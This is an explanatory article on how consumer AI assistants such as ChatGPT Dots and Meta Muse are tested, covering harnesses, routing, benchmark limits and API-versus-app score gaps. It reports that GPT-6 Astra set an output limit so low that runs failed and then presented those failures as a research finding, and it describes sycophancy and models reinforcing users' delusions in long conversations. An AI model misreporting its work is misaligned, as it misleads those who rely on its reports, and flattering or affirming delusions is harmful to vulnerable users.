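# Testing consumer AI assistants on everyday tasks

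## What is being tested when an AI assistant is tested?

An AI assistant is software that takes a request in ordinary language and tries to meet it. The request may be a question about roasting a chicken, or an errand such as comparing bags, planning a trip or writing to a landlord. ChatGPT, the best-known example, had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to a figure cited in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026). Companies, academics, consumer groups and reporters all test such assistants, and readers often see their results side by side, but the scores may describe different things. One may be for a trained network answering questions from a fixed list, another for that network working with a browser and a folder of files, and a third for the app on somebody's phone. What a reader can conclude from a score depends on which of these was tested.

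### Models, harnesses and assistants

The model is the trained network at the centre of an AI assistant. It turns input, mostly text, into output, and does nothing between requests. On its own, it cannot open a web page, look up today's date or send an email. Its output depends on its training and on the input it receives with each request, which engineers call its context.

Developers and most people who run tests use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own program send requests to the company's servers and receive the model's output. They write the instructions and can set some of the controls, such as how much the model reasons before it answers. Ordinary users type into a chat interface on a website or in an app, where the company has already made most of those choices.

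To do more than produce text, a model needs a harness, which some papers call a scaffold. Koc and colleagues define it as the software through which the model reads files and takes action. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for the instructions, tools, context and guardrails around a model. A guardrail is a check that can stop or change an action. The broader definition suits consumer products better because a guardrail, like a missing tool, can stop an assistant from completing a task.

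Most harnesses run a loop. The harness gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools, such as a web search and a calendar. The model then outputs either an answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as the words to search for. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time, money or steps.

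The assistant is the finished product, which combines a model (often several) with a harness, memory of the user, access to accounts and an interface. Two assistants can share a model and differ in everything else. A company can also replace the model inside an assistant without renaming the product.

Anyone designing a test therefore has to choose what kind of task to set and, independently, whether to test a bare model, a model with a harness or a finished product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put mostly exam-style questions to the consumer chat interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to the matching APIs. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, wrote 77 tasks of the sort people give an assistant, but they tested models with a harness, using agents that run from a command line in sealed-off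 containers. Koc and colleagues also tested models in harnesses, five of them, on 100 tasks based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. Olieslagers and colleagues gave errands to a complete assistant. A benchmark described as "everyday" may therefore not have tested the app that consumers use.

### What the products do at the end of 2026

For their first few years, consumer assistants mainly answered questions. Companies now promote agents, which also carry out tasks. Ortutay (2026) illustrates the change with an email example in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. A chatbot helps draft the wording, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

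OpenAI's agents are called Dots and are available in ChatGPT. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them to the $20 plan on December 2. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it can keep working after the user closes the app. The example tasks in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include watching for a rise in an internet bill and for apartments that fit a budget.

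Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can open a browser, fill in forms and book travel. Koc and colleagues cite Meta's report that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up within six weeks. Shopping was the most common use, and users often connected their email and calendars. Apple's new Siri competes with Muse for the same kinds of requests.

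OpenClaw, by contrast, is an open-source assistant that people install themselves and connect to their own accounts. It handles email, web errands and scheduled tasks. Users can choose the model, and Koc and colleagues ran it with 19 different models.

### One request, layer by layer

Huang and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a shopper who wants a bag under $75 suitable for full-day backpacking. Many bags would do, and the acceptable ones change as prices change or shops run out of stock. Even if an assistant's model is good enough to choose a suitable bag when given the right information, a user who types in this request can still end up without one. Wang and colleagues divide the path between request and reply into nine stages, including how the company's servers queue the work. A coarser division into seven layers is enough for this example.

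The provider usually hides the system prompt, the text it places before the user's message. This text may set a tone, give the date, describe the tools or specify what to refuse. An instruction to keep replies brief, though sensible for most conversations, could lead a capable model to name a single bag and leave out the comparison the shopper needed. Outsiders have trouble checking for this. Wang and colleagues had to use publicly circulated system prompts, which they warn may be incomplete or out of date.

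A provider can also send different requests from the same app to different models, a practice known as routing. Dots started out on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful public model, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch page. In November, Forlini reports, OpenAI began to route some of their tasks to models that use less computing power. This saves money and may not worsen the answers to most requests. But a router could class the bag request as easy and pass it to a small model that misses what "full-day" implies about padding and room for water, even though the company's best model would have caught it. Routing can also depend on the user's subscription or on an experiment in which the company gives different users different versions. A tester who tries Dots in October and again in December may therefore be testing different models under one name.

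Memory adds what the assistant has stored about the user. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives this as a reason for people who already work in ChatGPT to prefer a Dot, since they don't have to brief a separate app. A stored note about the shopper's height or dislike of leather would help here. But a note from August, when the same person was buying a child's school bag, could lead the model to search for small sizes, reasoning correctly from a fact about the child.

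Current prices come from web search, because a model's training stops at some date and prices keep changing. The harness runs a search and gives the model a few pages, or extracts from them. If an extract comes from an old copy of a page, it may show $69 for a bag that now costs $89. The recommendation then exceeds the budget, and the shopper wrongly concludes that the assistant cannot do arithmetic. A tester who checks a recommendation a week later can also mark a correct answer as wrong, because the price has risen since.

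If the user adds "and buy it", the assistant has to make tool calls that change something in the world. With permission, a Dot can fill in website logins that the user has saved in a password manager. It can also pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which gives the shop a payment token instead of the card details. At this layer, the obstacle may be outside the assistant, where a better model wouldn't help. Steele (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents from their platforms.

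Safety checks come between the model's output and the action. A Dot's owner reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a Dot acts. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Muse runs on a model called Muse Spark, while a separate agent called Sentinel helps to make sure Muse does nothing online that the user has not approved. Such checks can make an assistant safer than the model inside it, but they can also block a purchase that the user wants. According to OpenAI's help page on app permissions, the software on some versions of ChatGPT may deny a sensitive action outright when the user might have expected a request for approval, and the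 user may well blame the model for the refusal.

The last part to consider is display. The interface turns the model's text into headings, links, pictures and tables, and may also filter it. A phone screen might cut off the column with the prices, or a link might lead to the shop's front page, leaving the shopper with a recommendation that is correct but hard to use. Many tests cannot detect such faults. Wang and colleagues, for instance, strip the interface's replies down to plain text before grading them, which is fair to both sides of their comparison but means the grades don't reflect display.

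A shopper who ends up with the wrong bag, or none, has little way to tell which layer was at fault. Researchers often can't tell either, although they have measured how results change when the model stays the same and its surroundings change. Wang and colleagues point out that an outsider who cannot intervene at a particular layer cannot tell whether a change came from a new version of the model, revised instructions, or an interaction between the parts.

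### Who does the testing, and what they can see

The companies that build assistants can examine them most fully. OpenAI can look up which model handled a request, read the system prompt and find where a check stopped an action. It can also switch off one layer and run the task again. In November 2026 it introduced its own test, LifeVal, which covers errands such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. But in such tests the company picks the tasks, runs them and decides what to publish, and outsiders cannot repeat the work under the same conditions.

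A maker also can't examine its rivals' products as closely as its own. Olieslagers and colleagues work at Wajo AI, whose assistant, Fo, is the main subject of their evaluation. They could run Fo with and without its guardrails, but they couldn't do this with its closest commercial rivals, which run only inside their makers' services and offer no way for a program to set them tasks and collect the results. So they compared Fo with OpenClaw, which anyone can install. OpenClaw's own people are testers too. Koc works at the OpenClaw Foundation, and OpenClaw is one of the five harnesses in *ShellBench*.

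University researchers have no product to sell, and they usually publish their methods in enough detail for others to criticise. Through an API they can run thousands of identical requests and vary one setting at a time. Finished products are much harder to test. To test chat interfaces, Wang and colleagues opened new paid accounts with three companies and wrote software to operate the websites. They sent no more than 150 queries in any three hours and used a new browser profile for each trial. They still could not confirm that the model behind a chat window was the one sold through the API, and they note that the companies' terms of service may forbid such automation.

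To keep the comparison clean, the researchers disabled memory and personalisation everywhere, and web search and other tools wherever the product allowed it. But those are some of the layers that would have mattered most to the shopper with the bag. An open-source assistant eases the problem because researchers can read and alter the harness, though the model it calls may still be closed.

Consumer organisations, such as Which? in Britain and Consumer Reports in the United States, test an assistant much as they would a washing machine. They use the version on sale, ask what a customer would ask and have people judge the result. This tests every layer of the product, including the display, and the tester need not know how many layers there are. But the organisation sees only what a customer sees, so it can report that an assistant gave bad advice about a refund but not whether the model, the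 search results or a hidden instruction was responsible. The company may also have changed the product by the time the results are published.

Journalists can test assistants on more private tasks than an institution easily can, because they can draw on their own lives. For *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, Radochia (2026) gave both assistants the same chores: searching eBay for old electronics, sifting a real inbox for missed messages and planning a drive to Florida. This kind of test includes memory and connected accounts, which had to be switched off for the university audit, and lasts long enough for an assistant to learn a person's habits. Journalists can also question the company, though they depend on what it chooses to answer. But others cannot repeat the test without Radochia's inbox, and one person's experience gives little idea of how often an assistant would fail for other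 people. Dots also cost $100 a month at the time, while Muse was free, which Radochia admits influenced the comparison.

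## What does a leaderboard score measure, and what does it leave out?

A leaderboard ranks AI models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. Most of these are static benchmarks, in which every model gets the same questions in the same words and a program checks the answers against a key. The score shows how often a model's answers matched the key under conditions the tester chose. There is still little evidence on how well that score predicts whether an assistant can compare flats or sort out a refund.

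### From question to score

Suppose a test item reads, "A recipe uses 250 grams of flour for 8 pancakes. How much flour do 12 pancakes need? (A) 300 g, (B) 350 g, (C) 375 g, (D) 500 g." The answer key lists C. The tester's program adds a fixed prompt, such as an instruction to end with a single letter, and sends the text to the model through the API. The model may output several lines of working first, so the program has to find the letter in the reply. Wang and colleagues extracted an answer from 99.9% of replies by searching for set patterns of text, with a second model as a backup.

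An answer scores 1 if its letter matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark score is the average over all items, so a model that gets 912 of 1,000 right scores 91.2%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so a score of 40% is only about 15 points better than chance.

Some testers score a model without having it write an answer. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 models on common-sense questions by calculating the probability each model assigned to each option as a continuation of the question. They adjusted for length so that long options weren't at a disadvantage, then took the most probable option as the model's answer. This method avoids having to search a written response for the letter of the chosen option, but it requires the model's internal probabilities, which a consumer app doesn't display, and people don't use assistants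 this way.

### An errand beside an exam question

In one *EverydayBench* task, someone wants to rent a studio. The agent has to search public listings and recommend one to three properties within separate limits on monthly cost and the cash needed to move in.

The author of the flour question could edit it until it had only one reading. Real renters word their own requests, perhaps in half a sentence typed on a phone. (In *EverydayBench* the researchers wrote the requests, so even this is an imitation.)

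Renters also leave things out, and a question like the flour one, which contains everything needed to answer it, can't test whether an assistant notices what is missing. Huang and colleagues therefore included unstated needs that a user would reasonably expect an assistant to notice. For example, somebody moving from Florida to Minnesota needs advice about cold weather. In another of their tasks, the user plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, for short-term letting and asks for a quick check of the market. The plan fails if local rules forbid such lets. GPT-6 Sol, at its highest effort setting, noted that the property must be legally eligible but did not check the rules.

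Several studios may be acceptable, as with the shopper's bag, so an answer key with only one listing would mark good answers wrong. The correct answers can also change, unlike the 375 grams for the pancakes, because somebody else may rent a studio the next day. Huang and colleagues measured this effect by regrading the same outputs for all 77 tasks against later versions of the cited web pages. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30.

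Answering the flour question changes nothing in the world, but a renter might go on to ask the assistant to email the landlord or pay a deposit, and a mistake could then cost money. *EverydayBench* doesn't test such actions. Its agents only hand over recommendations, plans and files. Even so, success requires more than matching an answer letter. The costs have to add up, the listings have to support the stated rents and dates, and the renter has to be able to choose from the result. Tests like this are called use-case-driven benchmarks. Their tasks come from what people want done, and the score depends on whether it got done.

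### Content, task and context

Psychologists use the term ecological validity for how well performance on a test predicts behaviour in real settings. Wang and colleagues, following a 2001 paper by the psychologist Mark Schmuckler, divide it into three parts. Content is what goes into the model, task is what the model has to do with it, and context is the environment it does this in. Replacing the flour question with a message from a real cook would improve the content. Asking for a week's meals and a shopping list, instead of a single-letter answer, would improve the task. Running the request in the app, with the app's own instructions and search, would improve the context.

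Researchers worked on content and task first. GAIA (2023) and AssistantBench (2024) set requests that required a model to use the web, but their graders compared a short final answer with a stored one, which favours questions whose answers stay the same. WildBench took its open-ended requests from real users' conversations. On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, then Arena), visitors type whatever they like, see replies from two models and vote for the better one.

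Newer tests use tasks that are closer to everyday errands. Odysseys sets long tasks on live websites and gives credit for partial progress. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a test from Tencent and Fudan University that gives models everyday messages, fragmented notes and records of people's activities. It has 405 tasks and 5,348 grading criteria, about 13 per task. The tasks in OpenAI's *LifeVal* range from finding childcare to doing government paperwork.

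The table below sorts some of these tests by the kind of task and what is tested. MMLU and GPQA are sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU across academic subjects and GPQA in the sciences. HellaSwag describes ordinary scenes, but it belongs with these exams because the model only has to pick the most likely of four continuations.

| | Model | Finished product |
|---|---|---|
| **Exam question** | MMLU, GPQA, HellaSwag | The audit of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by Wang and colleagues |
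| **Everyday request** | WildBench, Chatbot Arena, CL-bench Life | Radochia's chores for Muse and Dots; the errands Olieslagers and colleagues gave to Fo; consumer organisations' product tests |

A model with a harness falls between the two columns. *EverydayBench*, *ShellBench* and most runs of GAIA and AssistantBench belong there because the tester chose the software around the model. The content and task in such a test can be realistic even though the context differs from the app's. The audit by Wang and colleagues has the opposite weakness, since few people would type its questions into the apps.

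### What people use AI for, and what benchmarks cover

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, compared common benchmarks with records of use. They started from a survey of more than 18,000 workers in Denmark and sorted the job tasks that ChatGPT could speed up into six capabilities. They then checked this list against more than four million prompts to Claude that Anthropic had matched to job tasks in a US government database. They assigned one or more capabilities by hand to each of the 100 most common tasks, which accounted for just over half of the prompts.

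Technical assistance, which includes coding, was involved in 65.1% of this use, and reviewing work in 58.9%. Generating new text or ideas was involved in 25.5%, finding information and summarising in 16.6% each, and data structuring, which includes reformatting, in only 4.0%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some tasks count in more than one category. Correcting a program, for example, is both technical assistance and reviewing work.

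Miller and Tang next examined 19 benchmarks that seven AI companies had used to present their models. These covered technical assistance, finding information and summarising, and a wider search found tests of writing. They found no widely used benchmark for reviewing work or structuring data. In the University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?*, Miller gives a request to check a report's tone as an example of reviewing work, and converting a reference list to another citation style as an example of structuring data. Hardly any of the benchmarks measured how much time or effort the user saved.

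The gap in testing how well AI reviews work is striking, since people use AI for this so often. But the mismatch between use and testing is less complete than the paper's general argument suggests, because technical assistance was both the most common use and one of the best tested. Its large share may be misleading, since Miller and Tang suggest that developers may send many prompts for one job, while a teacher or shop worker sends a few. Their data covers job tasks and predates Dots and Muse, so surveys are needed to show what people want done at home.

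Human votes don't fully solve the problem either. Miller and Tang chose Chatbot Arena's creative-writing section as the best available test of generation, but they note that its operators had not disclosed its prompts and that nobody knew who the voters were. A vote also shows only which of two replies somebody preferred, and both could be unusable.

### The case for static tests

Static tests have lasted partly because they are quick and inexpensive to run. In *EverydayBench*, the agents' average time per task ranged from about two minutes to more than thirteen, depending on the model and harness, and a grader then had to check the results against web pages. A multiple-choice question usually takes seconds, and a program can mark it at almost no cost. Testers can often shorten the test too. Wang and colleagues used a published selection of 858 especially informative questions in place of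 the 28,659 in six full benchmarks. Testers can also give next year's model the same questions and mark them with the same key, whereas the studio listings will have gone by then.

Fixed questions also allow a controlled experiment. To compare apps with APIs, Wang and colleagues chose widely used benchmarks partly because leading models already got nearly everything right through the API, so any loss in the app would show clearly. If they had used rental requests, a lower score could have come from the app, a change in the listings or an inconsistent grader.

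A static item can also isolate a skill. If an assistant recommends a studio that exceeds the budget, any of several layers may be at fault, whereas the flour question tests little besides proportion. But a benchmark's name is a poor guide to the skill it isolates. Gevers and Daelemans expected tests of social common sense to best predict performance on other social tasks, and tests of physical common sense to best predict performance on other physical tasks. They found little evidence of this pattern.

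Large gaps in scores on static tests are informative. If one model gets 90% of a thousand questions right and another gets 50%, chance can't plausibly explain the difference, and the weaker model will probably struggle with everyday tasks that need the same knowledge. A static test may be all a developer needs to rule out a model that lacks a basic skill.

### Saturation, contamination and wording

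A benchmark saturates when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. The same announcement gave 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. The best configuration in *EverydayBench* passed 54.55% of tasks, so that test is far from saturated.

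Faulty questions can make a benchmark's highest scores meaningless. Miller and Tang cite an error rate of about 6.5% for MMLU as a whole and 57% for its virology section. If the overall figure is right, a model that scores above 93.5% must be matching the answer key on some faulty questions, and further gains may not mean the model has improved.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains the test questions or close copies of them. The model can then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that this may have affected many models and inflated their scores. Developers can also tune a new model to a published test without copying any of its answers.

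Realistic tasks can leak in the same way once they are public. GDPval is a test built from professional work in 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that sells training data and evaluations, extended it and compared five models on the public tasks and its own version. Every model scored 13 to 27 percentage points lower on Mercor's version. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest score on the public tasks (78.6%) but the highest on Mercor's version (65.3%). Harder tasks could explain the general drop, but they explain the change in ranking less easily. A different mix of tasks might explain that change, so the comparison gives reason to suspect contamination but doesn't establish it.

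A model's output depends on the exact text it receives, so a different instruction or order of options can change its score even when the knowledge needed stays the same. The effect on rankings is less consistent. Gevers and Daelemans compared four common-sense benchmarks with revised versions, two of which paraphrase the original questions and two of which leave out poor items. Three of the revisions largely kept the original order of the models. The exception was WinoWhat, a paraphrase of WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. A user who phrases a request unusually may thus get worse help than the benchmark score implies, even from the top-ranked model.

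### Do general scores predict everyday ones?

Gevers and Daelemans compared their 23 models' scores on the common-sense benchmarks with their scores on eight other tasks, including recognising sarcasm and understanding indirect requests. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so they controlled for size and for results on unrelated tests of grammar, mathematics and science. They also tried to predict each model family's scores from the other five families.

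The benchmarks were most consistently useful for predicting how well a model could work out what a person with a mistaken belief would think, and how well it could judge whether a sequence of physical events was plausible. They were poor predictors of performance on tasks involving sarcasm or emotions in social situations. All of these tasks were short multiple-choice tests, some with only a few dozen items, and the models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and of modest size by current standards. Since prediction was this uneven even between multiple-choice tests, we can't assume that benchmark scores predict how well an assistant plans a holiday.

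A capability score that combines many benchmarks might do better, since the flaws of individual tests could partly cancel out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to produce one, but warns that the combined score inherits the benchmarks' lack of realism and probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is one such score, and it includes some of the models in *EverydayBench*.

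Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On *EverydayBench*, Fable passed 42 of the 77 tasks, Astra 38 and Sol 33. The index therefore ranked Sol correctly but reversed the order of Astra and Fable. Sol did best on the 16 lookup tasks, passing nine to Astra's eight and Fable's seven.

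These differences amount to a handful of tasks, and Fable ran in a different harness from the two OpenAI models. The index also changed. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October Fable 5.1 stood at 166, with Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 sharing first place. Opus tied with Fable at the top of *EverydayBench*. Models near the top of the general index thus tend to do well on everyday tasks, but their order on the index is a poor basis for choosing between them.

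*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found a looser connection between LMArena rankings and scores on ARC-AGI, an earlier series of the reasoning puzzles. Models with higher puzzle scores did not necessarily do better in LMArena's voting. This is weaker evidence about errands, because voters choose the reply they prefer and may never find out whether a recommended flat exists.

Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work, which, like household business, involves loose instructions and requires judgement. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, held the models to the standard the organisation would require of an employee. Fable 5.1 and Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra, which had scored 98% on the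 hardest FrontierMath problems, set an output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

Hong and colleagues point out that a manager would still reject or send back work that scores 65%. A benchmark average gives credit for each correct item, but somebody who has to check and repair the result may save little time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of the six models it covered, including the two that by then topped the capability index, met the standard for employees.

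## Do scores from the API hold for the app that people use?

Scores from the API hold only roughly for the app. When researchers put the same questions to a model through the API and to the app built on it, the app usually scores a few points lower. On some tests it scores much lower and on a few slightly higher, so no fixed correction converts an API score into an app score. Nearly all of this research used the chat websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, not their phone apps.

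Differences between the API and the app have already led to disputes about test results. In Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, a reporter asked Claude through the API whether climate change is a hoax, and Claude replied that there were reasonable arguments on several sides. The chatbot at claude.ai firmly rejected the idea when asked the same question. Some AI companies had dismissed earlier findings by Proof News because its journalists tested through APIs. Anthropic and Meta had told the outlet that the election safeguards on their chatbots did not extend to their APIs.

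A model's output varies from run to run, so comparing one reply from the API with one from the app proves little. A fair comparison has to repeat every question on both and keep all other conditions as similar as possible.

### The Stanford audit

Wang and colleagues at Stanford made such a comparison between March and May 2026 and published it in September. They tested seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, three versions of Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. For each, they used the API model that most closely matched the app, according to the company's documentation.

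The study combined 858 questions from six general benchmarks with three tests for faults that users might encounter. BBQ (200 questions) tests for reliance on social stereotypes. AA-Omniscience (200 questions) tests knowledge of expert facts in fields such as law, health and finance. AITA (100 pairs of posts about personal quarrels) tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with whoever is asking. Each question was submitted five times through the API and five times through the app, which produced about 102,000 replies in total.

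Several things besides the route could make two replies differ. The researchers tried to control five of them:

- **Routing.** All requests came from one network, all accounts with a given company had the same plan, and the five runs rotated between accounts. In a separate check on BBQ, the researchers found no reliable difference between accounts.
- **Personalisation.** With memory off, they also opened a new chat for every question.
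- **Tools.** Only Gemini lacked a switch for web search, so every Gemini prompt, on both routes, began with a request not to search.
- **Drift.** Companies update models at any time. The software held each question back until every session was ready, then submitted it everywhere within seconds.
- **Formatting.** The same program graded the replies from both routes as plain text.

Even the way a question is entered can matter. One website converted long pasted questions into file attachments, so the researchers' software typed them in instead.

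### Lower scores, and less consistent ones

Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse in the app, by amounts ranging from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking.

The apps were also less consistent than the API. Test-retest agreement is the share of questions that get two right answers or two wrong ones when a tester asks them twice under the same conditions. It averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the apps. Mismatched pairs were therefore about two-thirds more common in the apps, at 5.2% compared with 3.1%.

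| System | Accuracy, API | Accuracy, app | Agreement, API | Agreement, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 88.9% | 84.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 90.4% | 86.1% | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.8% | 76.1% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.7% | 84.1% | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.7% | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 85.7% | 83.3% | 95.0% | 91.2% |
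| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 90.6% | 88.7% | 96.8% | 95.2% |

Results varied widely around the averages. Of the 63 comparisons (seven systems on nine benchmarks), 42 showed a statistically significant difference. The API did better in 40 of these, and the app did better in the other two, both with GPT 5.3 Instant, on HellaSwag and BBQ. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the average gap was only 0.3 points and could easily be chance.

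The gaps between API and app scores were by far the largest on AITA, which uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each test item pairs a post whose author the forum judged to be in the right with a rewritten version in which the author is in the wrong. A model fails the pair if it sides with the author both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of pairs through the API but only 44.2% in the app, a gap of 28.4 points. Gemini 3 Flash Fast scored 19.0 points lower in the app.

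People ask assistants about arguments with relatives and flatmates, so AITA is probably the closest of the nine tests to everyday use. It also strongly affects the headline figure. A simple average of the nine benchmark gaps is about 3.5 points, and without AITA it falls to 2.4. Readers who care about factual questions should therefore expect a smaller gap than the headline figure.

GPT 5.4 Thinking dropped on a different benchmark, WinoGrande, which tests ambiguous words. It scored 94.0% through the API but 75.0% in the app. Guessing would score 50%, since each question has only two options. The gap also varied widely between the five runs, with a standard error of 4.9 points, while no other combination of system and benchmark exceeded 2.4. An intermittent cause, such as routing some requests to a weaker model, could produce this pattern, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

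Wang and colleagues liken the app's lower scores to going back one model version. Through the API, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark, ignoring which one scored higher. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored lower in the app than through the API by about the same amount. The comparison is useful for judging the size of the loss, but it wrongly implies that the older model scores lower. GPT 5.4 Instant scored below GPT 5.3 Instant on eight of the nine benchmarks and 1.3 points lower overall.

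### When the order changes

A shopper choosing between assistants may care more about which one scores highest than about the exact scores. Wang and colleagues therefore ranked the seven systems on each benchmark, once by API score and once by app score. The mean correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means one ranking gives no information about the other.

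On AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. On MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, it was 0.11. Chance alone can change the order of systems that score so close together, so the low MMLU correlation may be due more to the narrow range of scores than to anything in the apps. Either way, a large lead through the API probably holds in the app, but a lead of a point or two may not.

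The ranking of two models from the same company can even reverse between the API and the app. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%).

### Trying to recreate the app through the API

If the gap came from settings that outsiders can copy, testers could keep using the API with those settings. Wang and colleagues tried this in three ways.

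The researchers first tested whether the apps' hidden instructions, called system prompts, caused the gap. Purported system prompts are public for five of the seven systems, and the researchers placed these before the questions they sent through the API. If the instructions caused the gap, the API scores should have moved to the app's level. Instead, the average size of the gap shrank by 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from no change, and 22 of the 45 comparisons still showed a significant difference.

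The individual scores help to explain this. The instructions did change what the models produced, sometimes drastically, but often in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount:

| System and test | API | API with system prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, AITA | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AITA | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |
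| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0% | 92.6% | 75.0% |

Either the circulated prompts differ from those the companies use, or other parts of the app offset their effects. The instructions did make the API less consistent, however, lowering test-retest agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the apps' 94.8%. Hidden instructions may therefore explain much of the apps' extra inconsistency, though they don't explain the lost accuracy.

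The researchers next tested four models on BBQ and HellaSwag with different sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks each piece of text. Accuracy did not change significantly for any of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and the largest difference between settings was 1.6 points.

Finally, they varied how much the models reasoned before answering. This made a significant difference in one of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag, where scores varied by 2.2 points. Changing these settings raised scores about as often as it lowered them, whereas the gap between API and app mostly runs in one direction.

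The weakness is that the researchers varied these settings on HellaSwag and BBQ, where the average gaps were only 0.9 and 2.2 points, but not on AITA or WinoGrande, where the gaps were largest. On WinoGrande, GPT 5.4 still scored 85.4% through the API with reasoning switched off. If the app had turned off reasoning entirely, that would explain a bit less than half of the fall from 94.0% in the API to 75.0% in the app.

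### Long conversations

Exam questions take one turn, but people can talk to an assistant for hours, and some have come away with their delusions strengthened. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 handled such conversations, using 14 opening messages. In one, the user has slept only two hours and believes that lifts respond to their thoughts. In another, the user finds redacted vaccine contracts suspicious.

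Each opening started four 20-turn conversations, one for each combination of model and route, for a total of 56 conversations. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user, with instructions to be trusting and easily led. For the app, research assistants copied messages between Kimi K2 and the app by hand, using temporary chats so that one conversation wouldn't influence the next.

Two research assistants graded every reply. They looked for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the scores are the average totals per turn.

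ChatGPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the app. It scored 12.7 for bad behaviour through the API and 7.4 in the app, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 did better through the API, scoring 5.1 for good behaviour against 3.2 in the app, and slightly lower for bad behaviour (2.0 against 2.3).

A tester who used only the API would therefore have overstated OpenAI's progress, because bad behaviour fell by a factor of more than six between the two models through the API but by a factor of about three in the app. ChatGPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the app, so companies' APIs don't always make their models look better than the apps do.

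OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the API does this. That could explain why the app suggested help much more readily than the API. But the app's advantage disappeared after about turn 15, when ChatGPT-4o escalated and reinforced delusions about as much in the app as through the API. A five-turn test would therefore have made the app look considerably safer than it was in longer conversations.

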